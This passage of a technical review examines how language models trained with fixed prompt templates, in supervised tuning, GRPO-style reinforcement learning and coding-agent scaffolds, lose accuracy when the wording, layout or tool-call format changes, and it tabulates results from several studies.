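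The collection is less varied in other respects. About half of the instructions use templates from a single source, a dataset of search questions. Every training item also has the same layout, with the labels "Instruction:" and "Answer:". According to the relationship Patel and colleagues fitted, ten times as many documents would use only about 1.7 times as many templates.

They used the data in place of ordinary pretraining to train models with 1.8 billion parameters from scratch. The model trained on about 300 billion tokens scored 33.0% on MixEval, a selection of questions from standard benchmarks, compared with 24.0% for a model trained on the same amount of text from the original documents. The new data also gave better results on two tests of open-ended answers.

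Patel and colleagues did not measure robustness to rewording. They tested each question in only one wording and put it into the layout used in training. The higher scores could come from the realistic questions, the cleaner text or the variety of templates, so they do not show whether training on millions of wordings makes a model less dependent on any one of them.

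## Fixed prompts in reinforcement learning and agent training

Supervised tuning shows a model the correct answer and makes that answer more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The prompt usually stays the same throughout. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026), for example, describes mathematics training that used one template for the supervised examples, the reinforcement learning and the evaluation. The few studies that changed the prompt after such training mostly found lower scores, but nearly all of them also changed the layout, the answer format or the tools, so they provide little evidence about the effect of wording alone.

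Many recent studies use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to one question, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four answers receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5 (with n − 1 in the denominator). The first answer gets an advantage of 1.5 and the others get −0.5 each.

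The scoring program usually rewards an answer only if it is both correct and in the required format. A correct answer in the wrong format therefore gets the same score as a wrong answer, −0.5. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* that if every training prompt requests the same format, a model that follows the request gets the same reward as one that always uses that format. Lin and colleagues' Sokoban models had the same problem under supervised tuning.

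### Agents in text environments

The most direct test comes from Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*. They trained models to act in two text environments. In BabyAI-Text, the agent moves around a grid using six commands, such as turning left or picking up an object. In TWC-Medium, it tidies a room by choosing from a list of possible actions. The same information can appear in five forms:

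| Prompt | Form |
|---|---|
| P0 | Labelled lines giving the possible actions, goal, observation and inventory |
| P1 | The same lines in a different order |
| P2 | Sections between opening and closing tags |
| P3 | Running text |
| P4 | New section names, a new order and added context; used only for testing |

After training on P0 alone, Flan-T5 models with 78 and 780 million parameters succeeded in over 90% of TWC-Medium episodes with that prompt, compared with at most 45% before training. Aissi and colleagues report drops of more than 30% when they switched to P3 in TWC-Medium or to P2 in BabyAI-Text. Two larger models, tested only in TWC, lost between 4 and 19 points:

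| Model trained on P0 | P0 | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 7 billion | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Flan-T5, 2.7 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

Training seems to have caused the difference. The 780-million-parameter model's success rates did not differ detectably between P0, P1, P2 and P3 in either environment before training (p = 0.99), but they did after training on P0 (p = 0.045 in TWC-Medium and 0.0015 in BabyAI-Text). Training on P1, P2 or P3 alone also produced overfitting, so P0 was not simply an easier prompt.

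Badly formatted answers cannot explain the drops, because the agent chose among the permitted actions by comparing their probabilities. Missing information is also an unlikely cause, since P3 in TWC-Medium includes a hint, absent from P0, that misplaced objects belong in their proper locations.

The experiment keeps the task and actions the same but varies the prompts' layout as well as their wording. The Llama model lost the most with P1, which mainly reorders the lines of P0, so layout alone can cause a large drop. Much of what the models learned carried over to the other prompts. In TWC-Medium, the smallest model's average success across P0 to P3 rose from 0.28 to 0.80 after training on P0 alone.

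Aissi and colleagues added a contrastive loss to reduce the overfitting. It compares the squared distance between the representations of one situation under two prompts with the distance between two different situations under the same prompt. The loss reaches zero once the first distance is smaller than the second by at least 1. The model earned rewards only under P0, while the contrastive loss used P0 to P3. The table compares the success rates of this method and ordinary reinforcement learning on all four prompts in TWC-Medium.

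| Model | Four prompts: average on P0–P3 | Four prompts: P4 | Contrastive: average on P0–P3 | Contrastive: P4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 78 million | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Flan-T5, 780 million | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

P4 was new to both kinds of model, and the contrastive models did better on it. GPT-Neo, with 1.3 billion parameters, also scored higher on P4 with the contrastive loss (0.76) than without it (0.66). The results in BabyAI-Text were less clear. The larger Flan-T5 model averaged 0.82 with the contrastive loss and 0.85 with ordinary training on four prompts. The smaller model's scores still varied significantly across prompts.

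Aissi and colleagues applied the loss to the representation of the prompt, whereas CoIN applied it at the end of the answer. The test tasks were the same kind as the training tasks, so the result does not show that the benefit extends to unfamiliar tasks.

Steady performance on familiar prompts did not require bringing the representations together. Ordinary training on all four prompts made success rates in TWC-Medium uniform across them (p = 0.99). In the smallest model, however, the average cosine similarity between one situation's representations under different prompts was 0.38 before this training and 0.37 after it. The contrastive loss raised it to 0.81.

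### Templates in mathematics training

In mathematics, the prompt template can change how much a model appears to gain from reinforcement learning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math base models before any reinforcement learning. The R1 template, developed for DeepSeek's reasoning model, describes a conversation in which the assistant puts its reasoning and answer inside tags. The table gives average percentage accuracy on five benchmarks.

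| Template | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-Math | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| None | 33.1 | 38.2 |

Liu and colleagues then trained the smaller model separately with each template. With a suitable set of questions, all three versions reached about 40%. The apparent gain was therefore about 32 points with the R1 template but only 7 with no template. Much of the larger gain came from recovering an ability that the R1 template had suppressed.

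They suggest that Qwen's pretraining data contained questions joined directly to answers, so a question without a template would resemble what the model was trained on. The Llama and DeepSeek base models, however, answered questions more often when given a suitable template. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) also reports that templates significantly affected the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model.

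The choice of training questions mattered more when the template was a poor fit for the model. With the R1 template, training on a narrow set of questions led to lower final accuracy. With the Qwen-Math template, training on simple school problems nearly doubled accuracy on much harder tests. Liu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can strengthen reasoning a model already has without adding new knowledge. They did not train models with one template and test them with another, so their experiment shows the effect of starting with a poor template but not whether training made the models depend on their training template.

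*PrAg-PO* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) varied the template during training, drawing one at random for each question from a set of 13 for two small models and 35 for a third. The templates included free-form reasoning, reasoning inside tags, and a separate section for checking the work. Each template had its own format reward, in addition to the reward for a correct answer. The table gives the percentage of benchmark questions answered correctly. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, is the closest single-template baseline.

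| Model | GRPO | DAPO | PrAg-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion | 48.4 | 49.6 | 51.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 56.5 | 57.6 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 54.1 | 60.7 | 62.0 |

All these scores come from each model's default template, so they measure accuracy but not robustness to other prompts. Lu and colleagues also reported each method's best checkpoint on the benchmarks, and they had more checkpoints to choose from for PrAg-PO because it could train for longer before its accuracy collapsed.

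One PrAg-PO model was tested with several templates and had similar accuracy under each. Without the same test on a single-template model, it is unclear how much the varied training contributed to this consistency.

When Lu and colleagues varied the templates but removed the rewards for following their formats, the model largely ignored the format instructions and wrote free-form reasoning. Its accuracy was also lower and collapsed after about 1,500 steps. NVIDIA's prompt pool, which pairs each format instruction with a pattern for finding the answer, could supply the checks that a format reward needs.

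### One template compared with five

Tang and colleagues made a more complete comparison on questions about images. They trained two Qwen models with GRPO on either one template or five, then tested them with the training template and with templates drawn from a set of up to 15. They also tested the untrained models, which makes it possible to see what training changed. These averages, in percent, are calculated from their published scores on seven test sets:

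| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: training template | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: varied templates | Qwen3-VL-8B: training template | Qwen3-VL-8B: varied templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9 | 49.9 | 55.4 | 55.8 |
| One template | 52.2 | 49.2 | 57.5 | 56.3 |
| Five templates | 51.5 | 50.4 | 57.0 | 56.1 |
| PIRL | 52.8 | 52.7 | 58.4 | 57.8 |

The untrained models did about equally well with both kinds of prompt. Training the older model on one template raised its accuracy by 2.3 points on that template, but the gain disappeared when the template varied. Training on five templates reduced the drop in accuracy under varied prompts from 2.9 points to 1.1. On the newer model, the drop was smaller, and training on five templates gave no higher accuracy under varied prompts than training on one.

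PIRL, the method Tang and colleagues propose, also trains on five templates. Its reward separates format from content, giving 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 when the program finds no answer in the requested place. It also makes small changes, chosen to lower the reward, to the model's numerical representation of the instruction, and applies a consistency loss between the original and altered versions.

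PIRL's new reward and altered instructions have no clear effect on the drop in score from the training template to varied templates. On the older model's three exam benchmarks, the average drop was 2.3 points with one training template and 0.6 with five. PIRL scored 0.6 points higher with the varied templates than with the training template. In their comparison of PIRL's components, Tang and colleagues treat changes within 1.5 points as inconclusive, and they do not claim that either addition is individually necessary.

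The varied templates can differ in requested answer format as well as wording, so these drops fit both the template-overfitting and answer-format views. Another test in the study turned multiple-choice questions from one benchmark, MathVista, into open questions, and accuracy fell by 47 to 49 points for every model, including the untrained ones. Because this test also changed the task, the drop doesn't show whether the models overfit to wording.

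### Tool-call formats and agent scaffolds

A coding agent works inside a scaffold, a program that describes the available tools to the model, carries out the model's requests and returns the results. The model must write each request in a format that the scaffold can read. These formats differ between developers. For example, Qwen3, Mistral and Granite each use a different marker to open a tool call (*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, 2026).

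Qwen (2026) reports that training with a single tool-call template often causes overfitting to that template's output structure. The team trained Qwen3-Coder-Next, an 80-billion-parameter coding model, with templates that varied how the prompt describes tools, how the model calls them and how results appear. The formats included JSON, XML, Python-style calls and TypeScript-style interfaces. Performance on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, rose with the number of templates, even though the amount of data and the training settings stayed the same.

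This is a controlled comparison of few formats with many, but it measures success at repairing software, which is only indirect evidence about performance on unfamiliar formats. The Qwen team does not say whether the comparison involved reinforcement learning. In its reinforcement learning for software engineering, the team also penalised the tokens of invalid tool calls, which directly trained the model to get the format right.

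Qwen tested format-following separately, using prompts and tool-call rules from five coding scaffolds. Qwen3-Coder-Next produced correct calls 83% to 98% of the time, averaging 92.7%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 93.7%. GLM-4.7 scored 100% with one scaffold and 0% with another, so an average across scaffolds can hide complete failure on one of them.

In Qwen's experiments, training on data from one scaffold did not transfer strongly to others. Data from OpenHands, a widely used open scaffold, helped little with SWE-agent, while SWE-agent data helped moderately with OpenHands. The final model, trained on data from several scaffolds, solved 70.6% to 71.3% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with three of them. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, its score still ranged from 25.8% to 36.2% across set-ups.

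In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) compared fine-tuned coding agents with their base models. Their evidence mainly concerns supervised tuning, but it shows that scaffold effects are hard to interpret. The SWE-Lego and Nebius agents were trained on OpenHands data, and Nex-N1 was trained on several formats. The table gives the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved.

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
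|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, base | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| SERA | 54.2 | 33.4 | 35.8 | 26.4 |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5 | 50.8 | 26.2 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, base | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

Thangarajah and colleagues attribute the wide differences between scaffolds to fine-tuning, because the base models' scores vary less. The Nebius results support this, since the base model scored 2.4 points higher with OpenHands than its average with the other scaffolds, while the tuned model scored 15.6 points higher. But the Qwen3-32B base model scored 72% lower with mini-swe-agent than with OpenHands, a larger drop than for any of its three tuned versions, which scored between 29% and 69% lower.

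SWE-Lego scored very low with OpenCode because OpenCode could not read the format of its tool calls, so most attempts contained no usable action. This was the only case in which a tuned model scored below its base model. Excluding OpenCode, SWE-Lego's lead with OpenHands was 11.7 points, slightly smaller than the base model's 13.4.

Broader training did not remove the differences between scaffolds either. Nex-N1 did equally well with OpenHands and Claude Code but much worse with the other two scaffolds. Thangarajah and colleagues suggest that models learn a scaffold's way of planning. Asking two tuned models to write a plan first raised their scores by about two points. A model tuned on plans and actions from Claude Code alone also improved with other scaffolds, so training with one scaffold can teach skills that transfer. Scaffolds differ in tools, planning steps and handling of long conversations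 as well as prompts, so none of these differences in performance can be attributed to prompt wording alone.
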